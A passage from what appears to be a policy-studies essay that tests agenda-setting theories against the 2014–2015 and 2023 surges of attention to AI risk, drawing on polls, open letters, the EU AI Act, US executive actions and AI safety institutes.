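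His first model compared the groups week by week and allowed for each series's own momentum. Without that correction, any two subjects that became more popular over the same three years would look connected. The table shows how much more Congress tweeted in weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large but not exceptional increase. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance if no real link existed.

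| Subject of the tweets | Increase in Congress's tweets | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a similar increase in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2.4 percent more public tweets. A second model used data from the previous two weeks to test which group moved first. The public again led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. The public's tweets explained about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI.

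Schiff's conclusion that the public had no special influence on Congress's attention to ethics is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that the public had no influence. Congress sent only about two tweets a week on ethics, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the gap between 13.1 percent for ethics and 20.2 percent for innovation could easily be due to chance.

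Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Something other than the general public's tweets about AI must have driven most of the change in Congress's tweets. Specialists and advocates are obvious candidates, as Kingdon would expect, though the study did not measure their influence.

This evidence bears only indirectly on AI risk. The ethics keywords covered subjects such as bias, transparency and human rights as well as safety, and the study ended before the 2023 surge. People who use the hashtag #AI are also probably more interested in the technology than most voters. Schiff warned that the models left out focusing events, which could have prompted both groups to tweet. A link that appears within a week or two may not hold for hearings or for laws, which can take years.

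### How much does AI matter to voters?

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, voters put problems other than AI first. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led the list in a Gallup poll (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that 50 percent of registered voters called the economy "extremely important" and the same share said so of healthcare. The economy also came first in a Pew Research Center survey (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Another survey asked about AI too and found the economy and living costs well ahead of it (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

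Yet most Americans had a firm opinion about AI when asked. In a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, a view held by 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation.

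The question about human control is the closest of these to AI risk, but a person can want humans to make medical or military decisions without expecting a catastrophe. Concern about other harms was also rising. In another Gallup poll, 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Worry about jobs might therefore explain some of the wish for slower development.

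People can support human control of AI while ranking AI low among election issues, just as they strongly supported environmental protection in the 1970s but ranked it low. A low rank in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the public had considered the sacrifices needed to restrain AI and given up. In the September poll, people could call every goal important, so they never had to choose between them. Testing Downs's account requires a harder question, such as whether people would still want strict limits on AI if these meant higher prices, fewer useful products or letting China take the lead, asked both before and after a peak in attention.

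## Which account best explains the 2014–2015 surge?

The surge of 2014–2015 barely shows up in counts of news stories, but its main events are easy to date. All of them were things that prominent people wrote, signed or paid for. No AI system had caused a disaster, and almost nobody had proposed a law on AI risk.

### From a book to a laboratory

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue its goals in ways nobody could stop. A few researchers had worked on this possibility for years, but with small audiences. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August, and in October he compared building AI to "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

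The Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, held a private conference in Puerto Rico from January 2 to 4, 2015. The conference produced a set of research priorities, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). An open letter followed on January 11. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed it at first, and the total later passed 8,000, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The signers included Musk, Hawking and all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

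The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was much milder than the warnings. It mentions only "potential pitfalls", not extinction or loss of control. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want. They did not ask anyone to slow down, which may be why the heads of AI laboratories could sign.

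On January 15, Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. CSER reported that most of it was for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and policy. By July, 37 research groups had received a total of about $7 million, some of it from the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, according to Fortune (2015). The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of AI weapons and $1.5 million for a research center that Oxford and Cambridge would run.

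Later that July, AI researchers published another open letter, which called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. This was the surge's clearest demand for a restriction. But the signatories mainly feared an arms race in cheap weapons, which is a different harm from AI risk, and the burden of a ban would have fallen on armed forces rather than the public.

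In December 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several researchers founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that aimed to build advanced AI safely. The founders included some of the people most worried about the technology.

### How far did the alarm spread?

This surge fits Downs's pre-problem stage only if the alarm did not reach the public. The story did get coverage outside the technology press. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists coverage by the BBC, CNBC and the *Telegraph*, as well as by *Popular Science* and ZDNet.

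However, there is little sign that AI risk stayed in general news for long. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analyzed 399 articles that mentioned AI in five newspapers from 2009 to 2018, sampled in proportion to each year's coverage. Its percentages imply 10 articles from 2014, 24 from 2015 and 67 from 2016, so coverage of AI in general kept growing after the surge. Business was the main topic of about a third of the articles, while threats were the main topic of only 34. Reporters also described threats to human existence in vaguer terms than threats to jobs or privacy.

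In a 2016 interview that Robohub quoted, President Obama said most people were worrying about whether a machine would take their job, not about the "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence. His impression is good evidence of what Kingdon called the national mood, though it is not a poll. The defense of Downs therefore holds, but it means that his theory explains almost nothing about the surge.

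### How Washington responded

In May 2016, the White House announced a series of workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked for comments from outside government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had studied AI risk since long before the surge, collected some of the replies in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute offered four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to supervise an AI system when human feedback is scarce and how to keep a system from resisting people who try to interrupt it.

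Others wanted the government to discount the warnings. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI came from misunderstanding the technology. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, said that most AI researchers were skeptical of Bostrom's superintelligence and that "false perceptions of threat" should not hold back research. Its president had signed the open letter in 2015, which is compatible with this position because a person can support safety research without believing that catastrophe is likely. AAAI even suggested that officials consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could oversee them.

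The administration published its conclusions on October 12, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council acknowledged that "influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to the fear of losing control of AI, which clearly links the document to the surge. But it concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term ones. That follows only if no precaution with serious drawbacks is worth taking early, which the council could assume because it expected human-level AI to be at least decades away.

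Congress held its first hearing devoted to AI on November 30, 2016. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired it, spoke about economic growth, privacy and competition with China in his opening statement (*Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*). According to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), senators asked about long-term risks and brought up Musk's demon, but the witnesses thought other questions were more pressing, such as who is liable for an AI system's mistakes and how to keep bias out of its decisions. Inverse reported that Senator Bill Nelson also cited Musk, but for his prediction that robots would take people's jobs.

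Two of the five witnesses had been part of the surge. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had signed the open letter, and Greg Brockman was a co-founder of OpenAI. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman asked for research funding, public measures of AI progress, and more coordination between industry and government on safety, security and ethics, but not for binding rules. People who had raised the alarm, or were close to those who had, could now speak to Congress directly, but they still did not propose a bill.

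### What did the national strategy documents emphasize?

Governments soon began writing national AI strategies. In 2019, President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted AI principles that the Council on Foreign Relations calls the first global framework for AI policy.

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used the multiple streams framework to study 63 US strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. He labeled more than 4,100 paragraphs from about 2,300 pages by the problems, solutions, focusing events and indicators they contained. He also sorted these into a "traditional" group, mainly about economic growth, security and technical progress, and a "transformative" group, mainly about social and ethical concerns.

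| What Schiff counted | Traditional | Transformative |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention a focusing event | 40 | 10 |
| Documents that mention an indicator | 31 | 13 |
| Share of all focusing events mentioned | about 96% | about 4% |
| Share of all indicators mentioned | about 84% | about 16% |

Officials therefore cited focusing events, but rarely scandals, disasters or protests, even though ethics was a theme in 57 of the 63 documents. Innovation was the dominant theme in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. The most common "problem" was the need to realize AI's benefits.

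These percentages need careful interpretation when the subject is AI risk. Schiff put experts' warnings in the traditional group, so a document full of Hawking's fears would have raised the traditional share. Schiff's separate remark that the concerns of people like Hawking and Musk were "hardly present" is more relevant, because it shows that within a few years the government's main papers on AI barely mentioned the surge's best-known warnings.

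Schiff suggested that some ethical proposals went beyond what American policymakers would accept, and that others were not technically feasible. Acceptability and technical feasibility are both among Kingdon's conditions for a proposal's survival. Schiff's explanations are plausible for AI risk too, since nobody in 2016 had a reliable test for whether people could keep control of a much more capable system. But he inferred them from the same documents he was trying to explain, and he said they needed further research. He also did all the labeling himself. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, so the study cannot show what members of Congress thought.

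### Why did some states pass AI laws?

State legislatures acted sooner than Congress. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found 181 AI bills between 2018 and 2022, of which 27 became law. It divided them into consumer protection bills, such as Colorado's ban on discriminatory insurance algorithms, and all others, which mostly concerned economic development, such as a Utah partnership between universities and companies.

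Parinandi and colleagues estimated how a state's chance of passing an AI law in a given year varied with economic and political conditions. States were less likely to introduce or pass AI bills when unemployment or inflation was higher. The researchers think lawmakers feared that voters would see AI as a threat to jobs and blame anyone associated with it, but they did not test this by asking lawmakers.

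The timing also allows for other causes. The inflation figure is national, so it is the same for every state in a given year, and its apparent effect could reflect anything else that happened that year. Unemployment jumped in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. Even if the economic link is real, it doesn't support Downs, because unemployment and inflation are not costs of regulating AI. Bad economic news may have drawn lawmakers' attention away from AI, as Hilgartner and Bosk would expect, or changed the national mood, as Kingdon would.

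Parinandi and colleagues found no sign that states followed their neighbors or states with similar politics, though Baumgartner and Jones might have expected laws in one state to encourage others. Parinandi warned in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) that such measures of copying are imperfect. He also thought policymakers were treating AI as a "fairly normal policy problem" rather than a massive risk. The study doesn't connect these laws to the warnings of 2014–2015, so they aren't evidence for or against any account of the surge.

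### What lasted outside government?

The surge left no government body devoted to AI risk. The White House set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI in 2016, but its job was to monitor and coordinate work on the technology in general.

Private organizations were the more lasting product. The Future of Life Institute relied on volunteers in January 2015 and now has more than 35 full-time staff. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, which both existed before the surge, shared a grant of £1 million. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the money would make the Oxford institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people, but Oxford closed it in 2024. OpenAI survived and created a profit-making arm in 2019. In Peters and Hogwood's terms, the Future of Life Institute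 is a case of maintenance, the Future of Humanity Institute is a case of termination, and OpenAI is something close to succession. These are the famous cases, and the later history of all 37 research groups would be better evidence of how much lasted.

Downs expected institutions to outlive the enthusiasm that created them, but he meant government institutions. The pattern resembles Baumgartner and Jones's Downsian mobilization, with private donors in the government's place. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, given at a House hearing in 2018, describes OpenAI as having three arms, for capabilities, safety and policy. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, OpenAI was both advancing a technology and trying to make it safe, but unlike the Commission, it had no legal authority over anyone else.

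### Scoring the accounts

The scores below cover the start of the surge, its end and the policy that followed. They don't cover how the issue returned, because that depends on the events of 2023.

| Account | Start | End | Policy to 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Punctuated equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple streams | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Public arenas | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
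| Real developments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every account gets 0 for explaining the end of the surge because nobody has shown that attention to AI risk fell. Nerlich's count of articles on existential risk rose from about 2017. If interest did fade, cost is an unlikely reason, since the leading figures had asked for research that cost the public almost nothing. AAAI did argue about cost when it raised the worry of holding back research, but it made that argument to officials in 2016, and there is no sign that it changed public opinion.

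Real developments get 0 for the start of the surge, although AI was improving. The best system's error rate on a well-known image recognition test fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, and the open letter's signatories gave progress as their reason for acting. But the improvement was spread over several years, so it doesn't explain why the warnings came in a burst. Real developments also get 0 for policy, because officials and the people giving the warnings disagreed about whether progress was evidence of danger.

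Punctuated equilibrium was half right about how the surge began. A new image of AI as a danger spread among researchers and donors, but no institution with authority over AI took up the subject until 2016, and officials then set that image aside. Friction doesn't explain the lack of a law either, because there were hardly any proposals to block.

Kingdon's framework loses a point on the start of the surge because officials took notice without a disaster, an agreed indicator of danger or a change of government. Calling Musk and Hawking problem brokers, as a defender might, doesn't explain why officials listened when they did. The framework regains the point on policy. Specialists had a research program ready, with roots in an AAAI panel of 2008–2009, but no proposal for regulation. The White House endorsed research, and the government adopted no regulation. However, even a finished bill would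 probably have failed, because officials had decided that AI risk should not drive policy.

The public arenas model does best because it is the only one of the four that predicted a surge without a triggering event. A physicist and a technology executive were unexpected people to warn about machines, and their warnings were dramatic and new. The issue then did well in publishing, philanthropy and research but poorly in Congress, where jobs, liability and bias took up most of the time. That unevenness fits Hilgartner and Bosk's objection to the idea that public problems develop in stages. The evidence for the model is not strong, though, because it also predicts that a problem will rise when arenas have room for it, and nobody has measured how much competition the warnings faced in the winter of 2014–2015.

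## Which account best explains the 2023 surge?

Presidents and prime ministers took up AI risk in 2023, and by December governments had made binding decisions about it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had given AI tutorials in Washington for years, usually to a few congressional aides. According to the Deccan Herald, lawmakers and their staff packed his talks once ChatGPT became popular.

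| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| December 6, 2022 | EU governments agree on their version of the AI Act |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| March 22 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter calling for a pause in AI development |
| Early May | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to warn about AI |
| May 16 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies in the Senate |
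| May 30 | Researchers and company heads sign a statement on extinction |
| June 14 | The European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act |
| July 21 | The White House announces voluntary promises by AI companies |
| October 30 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| November 1–2 | Britain holds a summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the US announce AI safety institutes |
| December 8 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |

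ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The best-known warnings of catastrophe came later, after GPT-4. The delay matters because ChatGPT mostly drew public attention to an existing ability, while GPT-4 could do things that earlier models could not. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and the previous model in about the bottom tenth.

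The pause letter came eight days after GPT-4. Its signatories, including Elon Musk, asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's 2015 letter had asked only for research. Hinton's warning was surprising because his work on neural networks had helped make modern AI possible. The Center for AI Safety organized the May statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, perhaps because it didn't commit them to any specific action.

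### In Brussels, a bill was already moving

In mid-2018, 52 experts chosen by EU officials met in Brussels to discuss AI. They found gaps in existing law, for example on facial recognition, and made 33 recommendations the next year. Ursula von der Leyen, the new president of the European Commission, made AI a priority. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Kingdon's three streams had therefore come together in Brussels 19 months before ChatGPT was released.

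But the problem officials had recognized was a gap in the draft, not AI risk. The draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, school admissions and policing, and had no clear place for a model with thousands of uses. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who advised the Commission, sent back 20 pages of comments on the gap. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others raised it again in a public consultation in August 2021. That November, Slovenia suggested treating general-purpose AI separately. It was then chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on laws. France took up the idea in 2022.

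EU governments adopted their version of the AI Act six days after ChatGPT's launch. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) describes new provisions that would extend some of the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, with a later measure to settle how the rules would apply. Governments could not have negotiated these provisions in response to ChatGPT in six days.

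People disagree about how much ChatGPT changed the bill. The Deccan Herald reported that it "blindsided" policymakers, and Dragos Tudorache, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said it had revealed a "blind spot". Uuk thinks that people already knew about the gap and that ChatGPT made it politically impossible to ignore. He works for the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied for the rules, so he has a reason to stress its foresight. Still, the Council's text supports his claim that people knew about the gap before ChatGPT.

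In June 2023 the Parliament proposed direct duties for the developers of these models. France, Germany and Italy resisted in the autumn because they feared for their own AI startups, and asked for codes of conduct instead. The final talks lasted more than 36 hours. Agence Europe, a news service that covers the EU, judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed on general-purpose models, while national governments had more influence over the rules on police and security uses.

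Under the deal, all developers of general-purpose models must respect copyright law and publish summaries of their training data, though the rules are lighter for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. A new AI Office would enforce the rules, and the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* called it the first body in the world to enforce binding rules on AI.

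The Act's final text links the stricter duties to AI risk. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers of powerful models, along with cyberattacks and help with making weapons.

### In Washington, no bill was ready

American officials recognized the problem too. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told reporters that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", according to PBS. Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. At Camp David, Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which Reed thought gave him more to worry about (Fortune, 2023).

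The politics were favorable in the White House and less so in Congress, where Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate. Members of both parties wanted to learn about AI but lacked expertise. "We're not experts," said Representative Ted Lieu, who hosted Altman and more than 50 lawmakers at a dinner in May.

The policy stream held little that Congress could pass. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) describes two official documents that predated the warnings. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, set out five principles, and a government standards agency published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in January 2023. At the Senate hearing, Altman suggested an agency that would license powerful models, but nobody had a developed bill to create one. Even in the autumn, one new proposal, described by the law firm Pillsbury, would only have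 rewarded people for finding flaws in AI systems and ordered some reports.

The administration therefore used the powers it had. In May it asked the leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write their own safety promises. Microsoft sent suggestions, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, sent them back and asked for more. In July the four companies and three others promised measures such as outside testing, which most of the four already did.

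The executive order of October 30 went further. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to require developers of potentially dangerous models to report on their training, security and safety test results. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, covered models that could help people make weapons or that could escape human control through deception, so it too has a documented link to AI risk. But a later president can cancel an executive order without asking Congress, as President Trump did in January 2025.

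### Did readiness matter more than alarm?

Kingdon would expect the outcome to depend more on which policy proposals were ready than on how alarmed people were. If the level of alarm had decided the outcome, the United States should have passed the stronger law, since the pause letter, the extinction statement and most of the companies involved were American, and members of Congress heard the warnings in person.

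The alarm in Europe seems to have been no greater. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament talked about AI in much the same way from 2020 to 2024, even after ChatGPT's release, according to CAIS (2026), a German center for internet research. Its members mostly expressed confidence that they could govern the technology. Yet the EU agreed on a binding law while Washington produced an executive order and voluntary commitments from companies, as Kingdon would predict.

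However, the EU and the United States differ in many other ways. The EU had already passed strict laws on data protection and online platforms, so its officials had experience of regulating American technology companies. Whether a bill was ready also depended on politics. The EU had one partly because von der Leyen wanted one in 2019, and Congress could have spent those years writing its own if it had wanted to.

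Both Washington and the EU had plenty of friction, so the friction that Baumgartner and Jones could point to doesn't easily explain the difference. A divided Congress makes any law hard to pass. In the EU, France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population, and with any fourth country they could have blocked the bill in the Council. But opponents of a new bill in Washington only had to wait, while those countries could stop the rules for general-purpose models only by endangering a law that had taken years to negotiate, with a European election due in June 2024.

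Alarm looks more important in the history of the general-purpose AI rules than in the comparison between Brussels and Washington. In December 2022 European governments were willing to leave the details of those rules for later. A year later they accepted direct duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. The main developments in between were ChatGPT's popularity, GPT-4 and the warnings. Readiness explains why there was a law to amend, but the surge better explains why the amendments became so much stronger.

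The pause is the clearest case of alarm without readiness. It had famous supporters and wide publicity, but specialists had not worked out how a government would define, monitor or enforce it. No government adopted it, and the laboratories kept training models. It would also have cost the companies more than any other proposal, so Downs's theory could explain its failure as easily as Kingdon's.

### Did the large technology companies gain?

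Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, also use Kingdon's framework, but they focus more on who gained from the surge than on which laws passed. They treat ChatGPT's launch and the rapid spread of generative AI as a focusing event that further concentrated power in large technology companies.

In their account, these companies work in all three streams. They shape which problems people notice by hiring leading researchers, funding universities and controlling the platforms that distribute much journalism. They supply governments with technical solutions that look feasible and cheap. They also lobby, give money to political actors, and exchange staff with government. Khanal and colleagues conclude that the streams are no longer independent. This is a serious problem for Kingdon's theory if the same few companies help define a problem and then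 sell the solution.

Their evidence shows that the companies have many ways to influence policy. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT strengthened them, since much of that influence is older. For example, DataEthics.eu's summary, *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*, includes Google's dismissal of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, which happened in 2020. To show that a focusing event changed the balance of power, a study would have to compare the same companies before and after it.

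Lobbying did increase. OpenAI registered its first three lobbyists in 2023, and Altman met more than 100 members of Congress in the first half of the year. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the number of people lobbying on AI in Washington grew by nearly 170 percent over three years, to more than 3,500 in 2025. But companies also hire lobbyists when they fear harmful regulation, so these figures could reflect that fear as much as the companies' power.

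The companies had mixed results in 2023. In Washington, they helped write the promises they then made. In Brussels, binding duties survived even though industry groups warned that strict rules would leave Europe behind and three of the largest member states took a similar position. Taeihagh and his co-authors have since called the companies "super policy entrepreneurs", while accepting that governments are far from passive and that a public backlash can still stop the companies, according to the National University of Singapore, where he works. The evidence from 2023 better supports the claim that the companies had access to policymakers than the claim that they controlled policy.

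### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics thought the warnings of 2023 took attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud. In the headline of a June editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". If attention is as limited as Hilgartner and Bosk thought, the critics' fear was reasonable.

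Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the strongest version of the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, arguing that executives talked about the end of civilization to make present harms look small and to portray themselves as the only people able to control AI. He notes that von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and moments later praised the voluntary rules companies had written in the United States.

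He also says that earlier official documents, including American ones from 2016, did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. But that year's White House report discussed the fear of losing control of AI, though it set the fear aside. The December deal is also hard to reconcile with his account, because it kept bans and duties aimed at present harms, such as social scoring by governments and unsafe hiring software. The Parliament gave the most ground on facial recognition, because governments wanted the technology for their police.

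The evidence on news coverage is divided. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 that found only 13 percent were about positive uses of AI. A *Guardian* article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. These figures show that frightening stories were popular, but they compare bad news with good news, so they can't show that stories about extinction displaced those about bias or surveillance.

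Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, disagrees that doom dominated the news. He cites a 2018 study in which nearly 60 percent of British articles on AI were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage. But he acknowledges most of this research came before the boom in generative AI, so it provides little evidence about 2023.

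*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) classified 74 Swedish newspaper opinion pieces about AI, published up to October 2023. It found 31 mainly about short-term risks, 11 mainly about long-term or existential risks, and 32 not centrally about risk. None of the 14 pieces by politicians was about long-term risks, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces that were. After ChatGPT, articles on short-term risks increased most, while those on long-term risks rose only modestly. We would expect the opposite if long-term risks had crowded out short-term ones, although the sample is small and comes from one country.

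Experiments support the same conclusion. According to DIZH, a Swiss digital research program, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read dramatic warnings remained just as concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

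Institutions provide some evidence too. Biden's order dealt with bias, privacy, fraud and jobs as well as dangerous models. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. The Bletchley summit best supports the critics, since three of its four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers and only one concerned harms such as threats to democracy and fairness. The British organizers replied that other national and international bodies were already working on present harms.

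Even where both kinds of concern rose, present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that two things can increase together without either causing the other. For example, ChatGPT could have caused both the investment boom and the fear of catastrophe.

Most of this evidence fits a looser version of limited carrying capacity. A summit with four sessions on risk has to leave something out, but AI as a whole was getting more attention in 2023. The two kinds of concern could therefore grow together, as attention to related wars did on Bluesky. If AI risk took attention away from anything, it may have been from problems unrelated to AI, which none of these studies measured.

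### Was there a monopoly to break?

In 2022 the AI companies had something like a policy monopoly in the United States, and politicians kept deferring to them through the surge. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, invited Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives to a closed meeting on AI rules, and said the companies knew the technology best.

Baumgartner and Jones expect outsiders to break a policy monopoly by spreading a frightening image of it, but in 2023 insiders did much of this themselves. People would normally trust a nuclear company less if its head said its reactors might explode. Yet when the heads of AI companies warned of extinction, lawmakers asked them for more advice. The warnings made AI look dangerous, but they also made its developers look like the people who understood the danger.

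Several venues took up advanced AI for the first time, although not always because of AI risk. Italy's data protection authority was one of the quickest. Its action in the spring led OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in the country, as *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024) describes, and OpenAI restored service after making changes. The authority was concerned with personal data and children's access, and it could move fast because privacy law already gave it the power to act. That summer, the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, began investigating OpenAI's handling of data.

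International bodies were slower and had less power. Ulnicane (2025), in *Power and politics in controversies about governing generative AI*, finds that a few developed countries dominated the first international initiatives on generative AI, which she identifies as the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the Bletchley summit. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, approved a short statement acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and agreed to meet again.

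The British and American AI safety institutes were the new bodies most closely tied to AI risk. Their job was to test advanced models, but neither could stop a company from releasing one. They resemble the institutions of a Downsian mobilization. They depended on companies for access to models, so they were not in a strong position to break the companies' monopoly.

### Scoring the accounts

The scores cover the start of the surge and the policies agreed in 2023, but not how the surge ended, which can only be judged with evidence from 2024 and later. The start of this surge also brought the issue back after 2014–2015, so the same column supplies the score missing from the earlier surge.

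| Account | Start | Policy in 2023 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Punctuated equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple streams | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Public arenas | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Real developments | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Downs can explain the alarm, but he also expected the public to believe that a solution was near, and there is no good evidence that it did. His prediction about costly proposals fits the failure of the pause, but so do most of the other theories. If 2014–2015 had counted as a full cycle, the 2023 surge would count against his theory, because it was much larger than the first.

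Baumgartner and Jones's theory gets 0 for the start of the surge because most of the new venues became active after it had begun. The theory also gets 0 for policy because the evidence conflicts. New bodies appeared and the EU began to regulate models as well as uses, but the European Parliament's image of AI hardly changed, and American lawmakers still deferred to the companies.

Three accounts fit the start of the surge, and the dates can't fully separate them. GPT-4 was a real advance and also a focusing event for officials, and the warnings that followed were dramatic and came from surprising people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about AI for about two decades, argued in *Time* on March 29 that governments should shut down its development. His message was old, so GPT-4 probably did more to get him published there than the quality of the warnings did.

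The benchmark scores no points on policy. It correctly predicts that rules would tighten after a real advance, but it does not explain why Brussels and Washington acted so differently on the same evidence about the same models. Kingdon's framework explains that difference best, so it gets the point, but only tentatively. The Parliament wrote its stricter duties in months, and one transatlantic comparison cannot separate the effect of having a bill ready from the effect of the politics that made it ready.

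## What happened to policy after the 2023 peak?

Governments undid part of what they had created in 2023 and kept the rest. The table below classifies each result as maintained, replaced or abolished, the three fates Peters and Hogwood describe for organizations. Applying these categories to an executive order, a series of meetings and a set of rules takes some judgment.

| Product of 2023 | What happened by late 2026 | Fate |
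|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Abolished |
| US AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department gave it a new name and mission in June 2025, and it has since changed its name again | Replaced |
| UK AI Safety Institute | It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a narrower remit | Maintained |
| AI safety summits | The meetings continued, but from 2025 they were mainly about economic opportunity | Replaced |
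| EU rules for general-purpose models | They applied from August 2025, and the EU could enforce them from August 2026 | Maintained |

### What each one became

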